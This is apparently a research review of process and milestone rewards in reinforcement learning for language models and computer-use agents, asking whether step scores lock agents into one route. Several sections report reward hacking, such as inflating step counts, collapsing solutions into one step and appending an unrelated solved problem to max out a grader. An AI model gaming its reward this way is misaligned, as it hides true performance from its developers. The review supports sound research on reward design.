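False rejections may not be spread evenly across problems. In the survey, one verifier working without a reference rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Unusual methods may be most useful on hard problems, but these figures don't show whether the verifier rejected unusual methods more often.

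Human graders can have similar trouble. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the flawed reasoning behind a model's correct answers. One category, "Miracle Steps", covers leaps that look disconnected or incomprehensible to the annotators. Most of these leaps may well be guesses, but a valid leap from an unfamiliar method could look the same. The researchers dropped four problems that were too difficult for the annotators or had solutions the annotators weren't sure they understood. This makes wrong verdicts less likely, but it also removes some of the best tests of how graders handle unfamiliar reasoning.

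Accepting any solution with the right answer would avoid these rejections, but it would also let through every solution that reaches the right answer by a flawed derivation. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, tests graders on such solutions. One grader, Sci-Verifier, judged only 9.09% of them correctly.

The effect of false rejections on training depends on whether they follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. In one experiment on writing code, a model scored 20.8 with accurate grading, 16.0 when most grading errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false approvals. The two error rates added up to 70% in both noisy runs, so the result supports Agrawal and colleagues' view that false approvals are worse, though the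 score also fell when most errors were false rejections.

A model can learn to avoid what a grader consistently rejects. The survey describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. If a grader consistently rejected database queries, an agent could likewise learn to use the orders page instead.

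## What training on step scores does to capability and variety

A PRM's grading errors matter for lock-in only if training passes them on to the policy. Since 2022, researchers have compared policies trained with and without step-level feedback, mostly on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They have measured accuracy far more often than the range of methods a model uses.

### Early results and DeepSeek's judgement

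Uesato and colleagues made the first broad comparison of process-based and outcome-based training, using grade-school math problems. One model learned to imitate complete human solutions, which they counted as process-based supervision because the solutions show every step. Another saw a few worked examples and then learned from rewards for correct final answers. The first got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the second 23.5%. Adding a reward model cut these error rates to 14.8% and 16.6%. Outcome-based training therefore produced nearly as many correct answers with far fewer labels.

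The reasoning differed more than the answers did. Uesato and colleagues found that reducing errors in the steps required process-based feedback or something that approximated it. They recommend outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete test of the result, and process feedback in most other cases. But they counted only errors and did not count the methods each model could use. Comparing imitation with reinforcement learning also doesn't isolate the effect of a step reward.

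In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to outcome-only training with its reasoning model R1. An earlier version, R1-Zero, skipped imitation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes R1-Zero's only rewards as being for correct answers and the required format. The DeepSeek-R1 paper lists process reward models (PRMs) among the approaches that failed, because steps are hard to define and label and PRMs invite reward hacking. These were the developers' judgements, and they did not publish a controlled comparison of runs with and without a PRM.

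DeepSeek's suspicion that human reasoning patterns limit exploration was also a hypothesis, and it concerned the decision to skip imitation, not PRMs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports the company's view that R1 learned strategies such as checking its own work because it was rewarded for correct answers and didn't have to follow human-selected examples. R1-Zero's measured performance shows that a model can learn to reason well without step scores, but not that step scores would have held it back.

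The final R1 is not a test of the hypothesis either, because its developers gave it thousands of examples of human-aligned reasoning before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that they did this because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages.

### Small models that learn from reference steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared process, outcome and mixed rewards directly. They used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems and kept all other settings the same. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The mixed rewards were

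R = λR_process + (1 − λ)R_outcome.

| Weight on process reward (λ) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% |

Process-only training beat outcome-only training by about 10 points, even on final answers, which the process reward did not check separately. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the dip at λ = 0.1 occurred because the two rewards conflicted, but they report one figure per setting, so chance differences between runs could also explain it.

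The extra accuracy did not come with better reasoning. In a sample of 45 problems, only 10 of the process-only model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 18 for outcome-only training and 27 for λ = 0.9. The process-only solutions also differed more from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average compared with 3.6. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which reports that process-only training led to more valid steps and a smaller deviation in length.

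This reward fixes the decomposition, because it compares each step with one worked solution. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of three notebooks at $5 and three pens at $2. The reference multiplies first, getting 15 and 6, then adds them to get 21. A model that adds the two prices first gets 7, then multiplies by three to get 21. Only the 21 matches, so this equally valid method earns a process reward of 0.5 while the reference method earns 1. Even at λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.95 and 1, and GRPO will favor the reference method whenever both appear in a group. Palandye and colleagues tested one attempt per problem, so their results would not show whether the model had lost the other method.

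*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested a similar reward for matching a reference trace. When outcome training gave this reward no weight, models got worse at abductive tasks (inferring an explanation from observations) than they had been before reinforcement learning. A weight of 0.2 was enough to reverse the loss. This result is also for single attempts. It suggests that dropping step scores to avoid lock-in may also reduce some of a model's ability.

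### Exploits that change the number of steps

A model can also raise its step score by dividing its work differently. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a PRM that writes out its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 or 0. A failed solution with four correct steps and one wrong one earns 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19, it earns 0.38 for the same mistake. In training, the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 as the model broke simple additions into several lines. Of the ways they tried to use the PRM, this reward gave the lowest test accuracy.

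Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps. The model learned to put its entire solution into a single step, which earned the full score of 1 if it was correct. Rahman and colleagues call these two exploits step inflation and step reduction. Both change how a model writes up a solution but not necessarily its method, so a 39-line solution may take the same route as the 19-line one.

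Still, a reward that depends on the number of steps can favor one route over another. In the sales-total task, a failed attempt with one wrong step would earn 0.4 × 7/8 = 0.35 on the eight-step orders-page route and 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.20 on the two-step query route. If every successful attempt earned 1, the average reward would be about 0.81 for the orders page and 0.92 for the query. The query route would still lead, but by about 0.12 instead of 0.20.

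In a third exploit, solution appending, the model added an unrelated problem it could already solve. The PRM graded the added problem, so the training reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the real tests fell to nearly zero. The same exploit occurred with a reward model that gave only a final verdict, so step scores were not the cause. Rahman and colleagues stopped it by requiring a single answer with nothing after it.

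Their best-performing method did use the step judgements, but only to avoid penalising correct steps in failed solutions or rewarding wrong steps in successful ones. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the PRM's verdict alone and 38% for training on the true answers. Without an added penalty on the number of steps, this method also produced needlessly long solutions.

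### Limiting the PRM's influence

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, let the PRM act only when every attempt in a group fails. If at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails, training uses the ordinary GRPO advantages, and the PRM has no effect. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was:

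| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 24.8% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the damage from the PRM therefore came from letting its scores override a reliable check of the answer. The larger, 7-billion-parameter model was more robust, averaging 42.0% with outcome rewards, 40.9% with the product of step scores and 43.6% with VeriGate. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, and amount to 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

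When step scores were its only reward, the model seems to have learned to write solutions that the PRM used in training would score highly, whether or not they were correct. On a set of hard problems, its solutions scored 0.51 with that PRM but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's PRM. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both models answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly.

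The gate would also make lock-in very unlikely in the sales-total task. Even eight attempts through the orders page would almost never all fail, so the PRM would hardly ever act. It would act much more often on a task the agent could barely do, where an early push toward one route also matters most.

VeriGate's formula could create such a push. It credits each step with its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps. If scores run from 0 to 1 and every step gets 0.9, the first step of an eight-step attempt gets 7.2 and the first step of a two-step attempt gets 1.8. Among attempts that all fail, training would then favor starting on the longer route.

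*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), by contrast, gives correct solutions only a small process reward on hard problems, to leave the model room for trial and error, and increases that reward as the model succeeds more often. When every attempt fails, the method uses GRPO with outcome rewards alone. This prevents a mistaken process reward model from misdirecting the model early on, but the model learns nothing from those attempts.

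*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves successful attempts alone. In failed attempts, it uses a PRM to look for the first wrong step and gives partial credit to the steps before it. Of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% contained at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the solution on average. By continuing from these openings, a model solved 8 of 30 competition problems that it had failed 32 times each. It got 32 new tries from each opening, so some of these successes may be due to the extra attempts.

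During training, each token in a successful attempt gets a reward of 1. In a failed attempt, each token in the rewarded opening gets α, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.5, and the remaining tokens get 0. The method then subtracts the group's average. At first, the model gained reward by splitting its steps, much as in ScalePRM. Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of each correct opening.

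The size of α also limits how far a biased PRM can mislead the agent. Suppose the PRM accepts the first step of every failed orders-page attempt and rejects the first step of every failed query. Opening the orders page is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 on average, and connecting to the database is worth 0.9. The better route still wins. The ranking would reverse only if

α > (p_A − p_D)/(1 − p_D),

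where p_A and p_D are again the success rates of the alternative and the designer's route. Here the threshold is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. A smaller difference in reliability would lower it. If the query succeeded only 80% of the time, an α of 0.5 would be enough to put the orders page ahead.

### Outcome rewards narrow the range too

These methods try to keep step scores from distorting what a model learns from the outcome reward, but outcome training can itself reduce a model's range. Yang Yue and colleagues started the main debate about this in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that models rewarded for correct answers, without step scores, beat their starting models when each had one attempt but often fell behind when each had many.

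*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training can narrow a model's range of solutions early on, when the model mostly exploits solutions that were already likely, but that prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen the range. Longer training doesn't always help, though. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose pass@256 score fell between its 5th and 20th pass through the same data.

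A reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), improved results from pass@1 (one attempt per problem) through pass@256 (256 attempts). Each training round samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, adds a few solutions from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new methods stable. This shows that a model's range can grow during reinforcement learning, but the teacher supplied some of the new methods.

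The narrowing can be extreme when the reward favors common answers. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested training methods on puzzles with several valid solutions. One method, majority voting, used no answer key and rewarded answers that matched the most frequent one in a group. On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional structures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way found only 9% of the valid solutions, compared with 55% for a method that used true correctness labels and gave rare correct answers more weight. In several of the three-dimensional tasks, majority voting produced nearly perfect accuracy even though the model found few of the valid solutions, so a high success rate can hide a severe loss of variety.

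An accurate outcome reward doesn't penalise rare solutions in this way, but it doesn't protect them either. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that, for more than 80% of prompts, differences in reward had no statistically significant correlation with differences in meaning between attempts. It proposes dividing each attempt's reward by 1 plus its total similarity to the others in the group. Suppose five correct attempts use the orders page and one uses a query. If the orders-page attempts have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.3 to the query, each receives 1/(1 + 3.9), or about 0.20, while the query receives 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40.

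With this adjustment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.8% for ordinary GRPO. Some of that gain may come from better exploration, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the model kept more solution methods. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) encourages variety more directly in optimization problems by giving a bonus to successful attempts that use an uncommon strategy.

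*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most concrete picture of an agent repeating one route. The paper examines Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which calculates step credit from the results of the agent's own attempts. GiGPO finds states that several attempts reached and compares what followed each action taken there. This comparison gives each action a step advantage, which GiGPO adds to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

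In the sales-total task, two attempts might both reach the filtered orders page. If one then exports the file and fails while the other switches to the database and succeeds, GiGPO gives the switch higher step credit, without anyone having to list milestones. But GiGPO can compare only actions the agent has tried, so it can't favor the database if every attempt exports the file.

When Fu and colleagues asked a GiGPO-trained agent to put a spray bottle in a cabinet in a simulated home, it succeeded in all eight attempts and took the same route in seven. A version with an extra reward for visiting different locations also succeeded every time and used three routes. This is one illustrative task. The main comparisons don't include outcome-only GRPO, so it's unclear whether GiGPO's step credit contributed to the repetition. But the example shows that an agent can settle on one route even without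 a designer's plan to follow.

The repetition made the GiGPO agent less reliable when conditions changed. On tasks with known alternative solutions, it succeeded 99.2% of the time under normal conditions, compared with 97.5% for the more varied agent. When users told the agents to avoid certain locations, the GiGPO agent's success rate was 77.1% and the more varied agent's was 85.4%. When locations became unavailable, the rates were 77.9% and 85.4%.

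### Comparisons that add step scores to the same outcome reward

Liu and colleagues compared their method with outcome-only training and with two other ways of adding PRM judgements to the same outcome reward. One mixes the average step score with the outcome reward. The other gives a failed attempt partial reward based on the share of its steps before the first error. The table gives pass@1 and pass@128, in percent, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

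| Training | 4B base model | 8B base model | 4B instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 / 47.0 | 4.4 / 48.6 | 18.6 / 64.1 |
| Outcome only | 15.4 / 49.9 | 19.1 / 53.3 | 28.1 / 68.1 |
| Outcome and average step score | 12.4 / 46.5 | 16.0 / 53.6 | 20.3 / 65.3 |
| Outcome and share of correct steps | 15.6 / 44.4 | 15.9 / 51.2 | 27.2 / 70.2 |
| Correct-opening method | 17.4 / 53.4 | 20.5 / 59.9 | 29.5 / 70.6 |

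Outcome-only training raised pass@128 in all three models, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues described is not inevitable, at least up to 128 attempts. Adding the average step score lowered pass@1 by 3.0 to 7.8 points, but it lowered pass@128 by at most 3.4 points, and not at all in the 8-billion-parameter model. A loss of methods should hurt most when the model has many attempts, so this looks more like a general loss of accuracy.

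One result is consistent with the model losing some of its solution methods. In the 4-billion-parameter base model, rewarding the share of correct steps left pass@1 almost unchanged but lowered pass@128 by 5.5 points compared with outcome-only training. This put pass@128 below its level before training. However, the test had 60 problems, so 5.5 points is about three problems, and the other two models did not show the same pattern.

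Rewarding correct openings improved both measures in every model. Some of the improvement may not come from the step scores, because this method also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a gain from the step scores. In a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the tree's depth when only outcomes are rewarded, but only about linearly when correct openings are rewarded.

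Other studies also find that step scores can preserve variety. With Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards, pass@k stayed higher than with outcome-only training up to k = 128. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a similar result for data-analysis agents, whose tasks are closer to the sales-total task. With outcome rewards alone, pass@3 did not grow, and entropy, a measure of randomness in the model's choices, fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps. With process rewards added, pass@3 rose and entropy stayed around 0.18, though more randomness does not necessarily mean that the agents took more routes.

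The effect of step rewards on variety may also depend on the learning algorithm. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), Q-learning with process rewards preserved varied outputs better than policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. With outcome rewards alone, Q-learning fell to almost zero accuracy.

There is strong evidence that step scores can make a model inflate or merge its steps, and that a PRM can lower accuracy when it competes with a reliable outcome check. The evidence does not show that step scores generally narrow a model's range more than outcome rewards do, and several of these comparisons suggest the opposite. But pass@k and entropy don't measure whether an agent has abandoned a particular route. Fu and colleagues already record which locations an agent visits, so they could compare routes directly by adding runs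 with outcome-only GRPO and runs with a designer's milestones.

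## Milestone rewards for computer-use and web agents

The designer's plan for agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop programs is often an explicit list of milestones. A milestone might be a line of text, such as "open the orders page", or an event that the software can detect. This makes lock-in easier to study than in mathematics, because one can work out what score an alternative route would get.

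### Recipes from successful attempts

*ProgRM* (2025) gets its milestones from attempts that worked. For each task, the method collects successful trajectories and groups those that resemble one another. It measures resemblance with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of actions that appears in both trajectories in the same order, with or without other actions in between:

similarity = (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the shorter trajectory).

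For example, an agent might open the orders page, scroll, filter, export and report in one attempt. In another, it might open the orders page, filter, export, check a help page and report. Each attempt has five actions and they share four, so their similarity is 0.8. The actions common to a whole group become that group's "recipe".

Progress is the agent's position in the recipe. In a four-step recipe, an action that matches the third step is labeled 0.75, and an action that matches no step keeps the label of the last matched step. A language model learns to predict these labels from the agent's past actions and current screen. The reward for each action is the change in predicted progress.

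A task can have several recipes, and the method labels each attempt with the recipe it completes most fully. The database query in the sales-total task could therefore have its own recipe, but only if it had already succeeded in an attempt collected before reinforcement learning starts, because the recipes come from those attempts.

A missing recipe can change which route earns more reward. Without discounting, an attempt's rewards add up to its final progress. Suppose the model predicts every label exactly and a wrong total doesn't match the recipe's last step. An orders-page attempt then ends at 1 if the total is right and 0.75 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925. A successful query also ends at 1, because its report matches the end of the orders-page recipe, but a failed query ends at 0. The query therefore averages 0.9, slightly less than the orders page.

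If the query had its own two-step recipe, a failed query would end at 0.5 and the query's average would rise to 0.95, enough to win. But that win also depends on how finely the other recipe divides the task. If the orders-page recipe kept all eight steps, an attempt with a wrong total would end at 7/8 and the orders page would average about 0.96, higher than the query's average. The preference comes entirely from partial credit for failed attempts, which also makes the method useful when successes are rare.

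The gain from recipes was tiny in the paper's own test of 150 tasks in an Android app for the how-to site WikiHow. An agent trained with recipe-based progress completed 59.3% of the tasks, one task more than an agent trained with a learned judge of the final result (58.7%). When the app's built-in milestone signals replaced the recipes, the agent completed 62.0%. The outcome judge was also a weak baseline, because 22% of all its verdicts wrongly accepted a failed attempt, compared with 7% for the recipe-trained model. An accurate check of the result might have closed or reversed the gap.

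### Milestones that change when a better route succeeds

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes ADMIRE, a method for phone agents that starts without any milestones. When the agent first completes a task, the language model GPT-4o extracts the essential steps from that attempt, and these become the first milestones. They therefore follow the route the agent succeeded with, which may differ from the one a designer would have chosen.

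ADMIRE then looks for these milestones in order. A small language model converts the next unreached milestone and a description of the agent's current action into vectors and measures their similarity. If the similarity is above 0.75, the milestone counts as reached and ADMIRE moves on to the next one. ADMIRE never compares an action with later milestones, so an agent that skips the first milestone gets no credit for reaching the third.

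In a successful attempt, each step that matches a milestone earns its similarity score, and other steps earn zero. In a failed attempt, every step earns the fraction of listed milestones reached, and matching steps also earn half their similarity score. ADMIRE multiplies these step rewards by a weight that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per training epoch. It then adds the result to the outcome reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

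Suppose the agent first succeeds through the orders page, and GPT-4o lists the usual three milestones: open the orders page, filter by month, export. A later attempt succeeds by querying the database instead. GPT-4o then receives that attempt and the existing list, with instructions to keep the list unless the new attempt shows "more minimal, precise, or effective" actions. If GPT-4o rewrites the list, the only milestone might be "query the database for the month's orders".

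ADMIRE credits each step with its own reward, so what matters for the choice of route is how much the first step earns. Assume that every match has a similarity of 1, that the weight is still 0.3, and that failed attempts reach all the milestones on their own route:

| Milestone list | First step | If the total is right | If it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Open the orders page | 1.30 | 0.45 | 1.045 |
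| Original | Query the database | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Revised | Open the orders page | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Revised | Query the database | 1.30 | 0.45 | 1.215 |

Under the original list, the pointer doesn't advance until the agent opens the orders page, and the query never moves it. A successful query still earns the full outcome reward, but opening the orders page earns more on average. The weight shrinks during training, though, and once it falls below about 0.17, after about 55 epochs, the query's first step earns more even if GPT-4o never changes the list. Zheng and colleagues trained for more than 200 epochs, so the ranking would have time to recover, provided the agent still tried the query occasionally.

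After the revision, the same rule favors the query and gives no credit for the orders page. ADMIRE updates the list before it scores a batch of attempts, so the first successful query can benefit from the revision it prompts.

But the revised list exaggerates the query's advantage, from a true margin of 0.2 to more than 0.5, and GPT-4o bases its decision on one successful attempt, without data on how often each route works. If the query succeeded only half the time, its first step would still average 0.875 under the revised list, compared with 0.70 for the orders page. A short route that worked once could therefore displace a more reliable one until the weight had shrunk far enough, which would take about 63 epochs. An adaptive list can thus also cause lock-in, to the route that the language model judges most elegant.

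### Fixed and adaptive lists compared

Zheng and colleagues also trained agents with fixed milestones, which comes close to a direct test of what a fixed decomposition costs. Human annotators wrote the fixed lists, following the same instructions as GPT-4o. The agents trained on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 real phone apps. The researchers then tested them there and on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 short tasks in a simulated app that played no part in training. The table gives success rates in percent for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

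| Training reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.1 | 52.1 | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Outcome only | 26.7 | 55.6 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Outcome and fixed milestones | 28.4 | 55.6 | 41.4 | 63.0 |
| Outcome and adaptive milestones | 31.0 | 57.6 | 44.0 | 61.1 |

The last two rows differ in who wrote the list as well as in whether it could be revised, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of keeping the list fixed. On AndroidWorld, both models did 2.6 points worse with the fixed list, a difference of about three tasks. On MobileMiniWob++, the larger model did slightly better with the fixed list. Differences this small could easily come from chance.

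Another run with the 3-billion-parameter model controls for who wrote the milestones. GPT-4o had written and revised these milestones while the larger model trained, and the researchers then froze them. The smaller model scored 27.6% on AndroidWorld and 54.4% on MobileMiniWob++, lower than with a list revised during its own training. This supports the idea that milestones work best when they follow the agent's own behavior, though the gap on AndroidWorld is again only about four tasks.

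These results don't suggest that lock-in lowers performance much on average. The human-written lists never did worse than outcome reward alone, and for the larger model on MobileMiniWob++ they did 11.9 points better. The frozen GPT-4o list did about as well as outcome reward, slightly better on AndroidWorld and slightly worse on MobileMiniWob++. On these figures, writing a fixed list is a better choice than having none.

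The average could still hide a large drop in success on a few tasks. AndroidWorld agents act by tapping, typing and scrolling, so they probably seldom have an alternative as different from the expected route as a database query. Zheng and colleagues' example of a typical improvement is using a search bar instead of scrolling. Success rates also don't show which route an agent took.

In one case study, on a task that involves deleting a note, an agent trained with four fixed milestones often reached the first two but seldom the later ones. With adaptive milestones, it kept reaching all four. Zheng and colleagues explain that the agent's behavior had drifted away from the fixed list, so most of the extra reward disappeared halfway through the task. If they are right, this is close to the opposite of lock-in, because the agent left the fixed route and lost guidance as a result.

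A milestone reward can also fail to recognize that an action matches a milestone. On 500 pairs of actions and milestones that people had labelled, ADMIRE's similarity test was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o, which took about 70 times as long. Because the pointer advances only after the current milestone is matched, an agent can lose credit for everything after one missed match, even when it follows the expected route.

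### Subgoals inferred after the attempt

In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a task on a graphical interface may have several valid routes, and that a reference list of subgoals can fail to credit progress on routes it doesn't cover. Their method instead infers the subgoals from what the agent did.

After each attempt, a critic (a language model with 27 billion parameters) reads the task and the agent's own account of its actions. It divides the attempt into groups of consecutive actions, each with a subgoal. An attempt that uses the orders page might be divided into "find the month's orders" and "work out the total", while one that queries the database might have the single subgoal "get the total from the database". The query attempt doesn't violate a list of subgoals because none is set in advance.

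The critic then gives each action two labels. One records whether the action had its intended effect, and the other how much it contributed to the subgoal, on a scale from harmful to decisive. A fixed table turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1. The critic scores each group in the same way and reviews those scores once it has seen the whole attempt. The reward for an action is

r = r_action × (0.1 + 0.9 × r_group).

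A perfectly executed, decisive query has an action score of 1. The query receives 1 if the critic also rates its group as decisive, but 0.28 if the critic rates the use of the database as an unnecessary detour and gives the group 0.2. The attempt can still get full credit for a correct total, because training adds these step scores, at half weight, to the ordinary outcome advantage.

The score can therefore still depend on which route the critic prefers. Before scoring a group, the critic writes a reference that includes a "preferred process". Its instructions allow other processes that reach the same result, but favor formulas and batch edits over changing spreadsheet cells one by one. Shang and colleagues examined 65 of the critic's mistakes and found that the most common cause, accounting for 27, was insufficient knowledge of the application. In one case, the reference pointed to Chrome's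 password manager for a task that needed the cookie settings. Even without the fixed list, an agent can lose credit for a correct route if the critic's reference is wrong about the application.

The critic also rejects many valid steps. On a benchmark where people had labelled every step, it found 57.0% of the errors, but only 30.9% of the steps it marked as errors were errors. With the same language model, SeekJudge, which judges each step in a local window, found 30.8% of the errors, and 44.0% of the steps it marked as errors were errors. Shang and colleagues value the higher detection rate because a missed error can reinforce a bad action. For an unfamiliar route, false alarms are a bigger concern than missed errors, although the benchmark doesn't group steps by route.

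In training, the method came out ahead by a modest margin. The agents, which had 7 billion parameters, attempted 140 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld in the Chrome browser and two office programs:

| Training | Success rate, mean of three tests | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.6% | 2.9 |
| Outcome reward | 30.4% | 5.1 |
| Outcome reward and SeekJudge | 31.4% | 5.5 |
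| Outcome reward and adaptive groups | 34.5% | 5.7 |

The 4.1-point improvement over outcome reward is smaller than either standard deviation. Those deviations come from testing the same trained agent three times, so they leave out variation between training runs. Shang and colleagues also did not train an agent with milestone rewards, so they did not test the claim that reference milestones hold agents back. Their results do suggest that good step scores help.

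### Milestones that successful agents skip

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides better evidence that explicit plans miss valid routes, although its results otherwise favor subgoals. In its method, MiRA, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes subgoals for each web task, and a second model learns to predict progress through them. The agent earns a reward proportional to the change in predicted progress, in addition to the reward for success. On 165 web tasks, a 12-billion-parameter agent trained with MiRA succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the same base model trained with WebRL, an earlier method without subgoal rewards.

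Wang, Gooding and colleagues checked the subgoals against an agent's attempts and found that attempts that completed more subgoals were more likely to succeed. But only about 60% of the successful attempts completed every subgoal. They attribute the rest to valid alternative paths that bypassed some subgoals. Some of the gap may also come from errors by the model that checks whether subgoals were completed.

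That agent had trained with MiRA, which rewarded it for reaching subgoals. It still missed at least one subgoal in about 40% of its successes, so the rewards had not forced it to follow the whole plan. It is unclear how far it departed from the plan, because skipping a confirmation page counts the same as finding a new approach.

MiRA's reward has almost the same form as potential-based shaping, but predicted progress rises towards 1 at the end of a successful attempt instead of returning to 0. A route's total reward therefore depends on how much progress the model predicts at its end. The researchers acknowledge that they use a practical version of shaping without its strict guarantee.

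*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents BEACON, a method whose milestones are changes that the environment can detect, such as picking up an object or finishing heating it. Every action on the way to a milestone earns a reward, and actions closer to the milestone earn more. BEACON also compares each action with those of other attempts that got as far, so a mistake near the end doesn't reduce the credit for good early actions. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with BEACON succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 72.8% for GRPO with outcome rewards. On the longest tasks, the success rates were 92.9% and 53.5%.

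These are the largest gains from milestones among the agents discussed here, and they come from tasks where most milestones are necessary steps. For example, an agent can't deliver a heated potato without heating it. Such milestones can cause little lock-in, like the flags that an agent had to collect in order. The third milestone in the sales-total task is different, because an agent can find the total without exporting anything.

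### New tasks and changed interfaces

An agent that has settled on one way of working may do badly when the task or the interface changes. Xia, Fan and colleagues found a severe case of this in *AgentRM* (2025) when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on one kind of task and tested it on others. Training on the shopping simulation WebShop raised the model's score there by 3.6 points but lowered it by 34.3 points on ALFWorld and 44.4 on a set of simulated science experiments. Training on either of the other two also raised the score on the training task and lowered it on the others.

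Small changes to a familiar task also lowered success rates. Xia and colleagues changed the available actions in ALFWorld's instructions in five ways and tested two existing agents trained on ALFWorld. Agent-FLAN's success rate fell from 67.2% to between 1.5% and 52.2%, and AgentGym's fell from 61.9% to between 5.9% and 49.2%. The researchers suspect that these agents had memorised which actions go with which instructions.

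Xia and colleagues fine-tuned their own policy by imitation, training it to reproduce the actions in expert trajectories, and left reinforcement learning for later work. The losses from fine-tuning therefore shouldn't be counted against step-level feedback. Imitation makes the demonstrated action more likely at every step, even if another action would have worked. With a milestone reward, the agent is free to try different actions between milestones, and if the designer also includes an outcome reward, the agent can still earn it after missing a milestone.

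The step scores in the same study transferred much better. The researchers trained a separate reward model to estimate how promising each intermediate state was, then used it to choose the best of five attempts by a policy. Training the reward model only on WebShop raised scores on ALFWorld by 5.7 points and on the science tasks by 16.3. The largest drop that any single-task reward model caused on another task was 2.1 points. When the full reward model guided a policy without fine-tuning, success on the altered versions of ALFWorld stayed between 48.5% and 54.5%. Choosing among finished attempts doesn't change the policy, so these results don't show the effect of using the same scores to train it.

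BEACON gives another reason to distinguish milestone rewards from imitation. A model trained to imitate ideal ALFWorld trajectories succeeded only 43% of the time, less than half as often as the one trained with milestone rewards. The gap would probably be smaller if the milestones had only taught the agent to copy a plan.

When researchers used step scores in reinforcement learning, the results on unfamiliar tasks were mostly favorable. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, outcome-only training on AndroidWorld lowered the larger model's success on MobileMiniWob++ from 57.6% to 51.1%, while both kinds of milestones raised it above 60%. Shang and colleagues kept 65 OSWorld tasks out of training, and their starting model solved none of them. Outcome reward raised success on these tasks to 6.2% (about four tasks), and adaptive groups raised it to 9.2% (about six). Changing the interface of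 a task the agent had already learned would better test whether it knew more than one route, but neither experiment did this.

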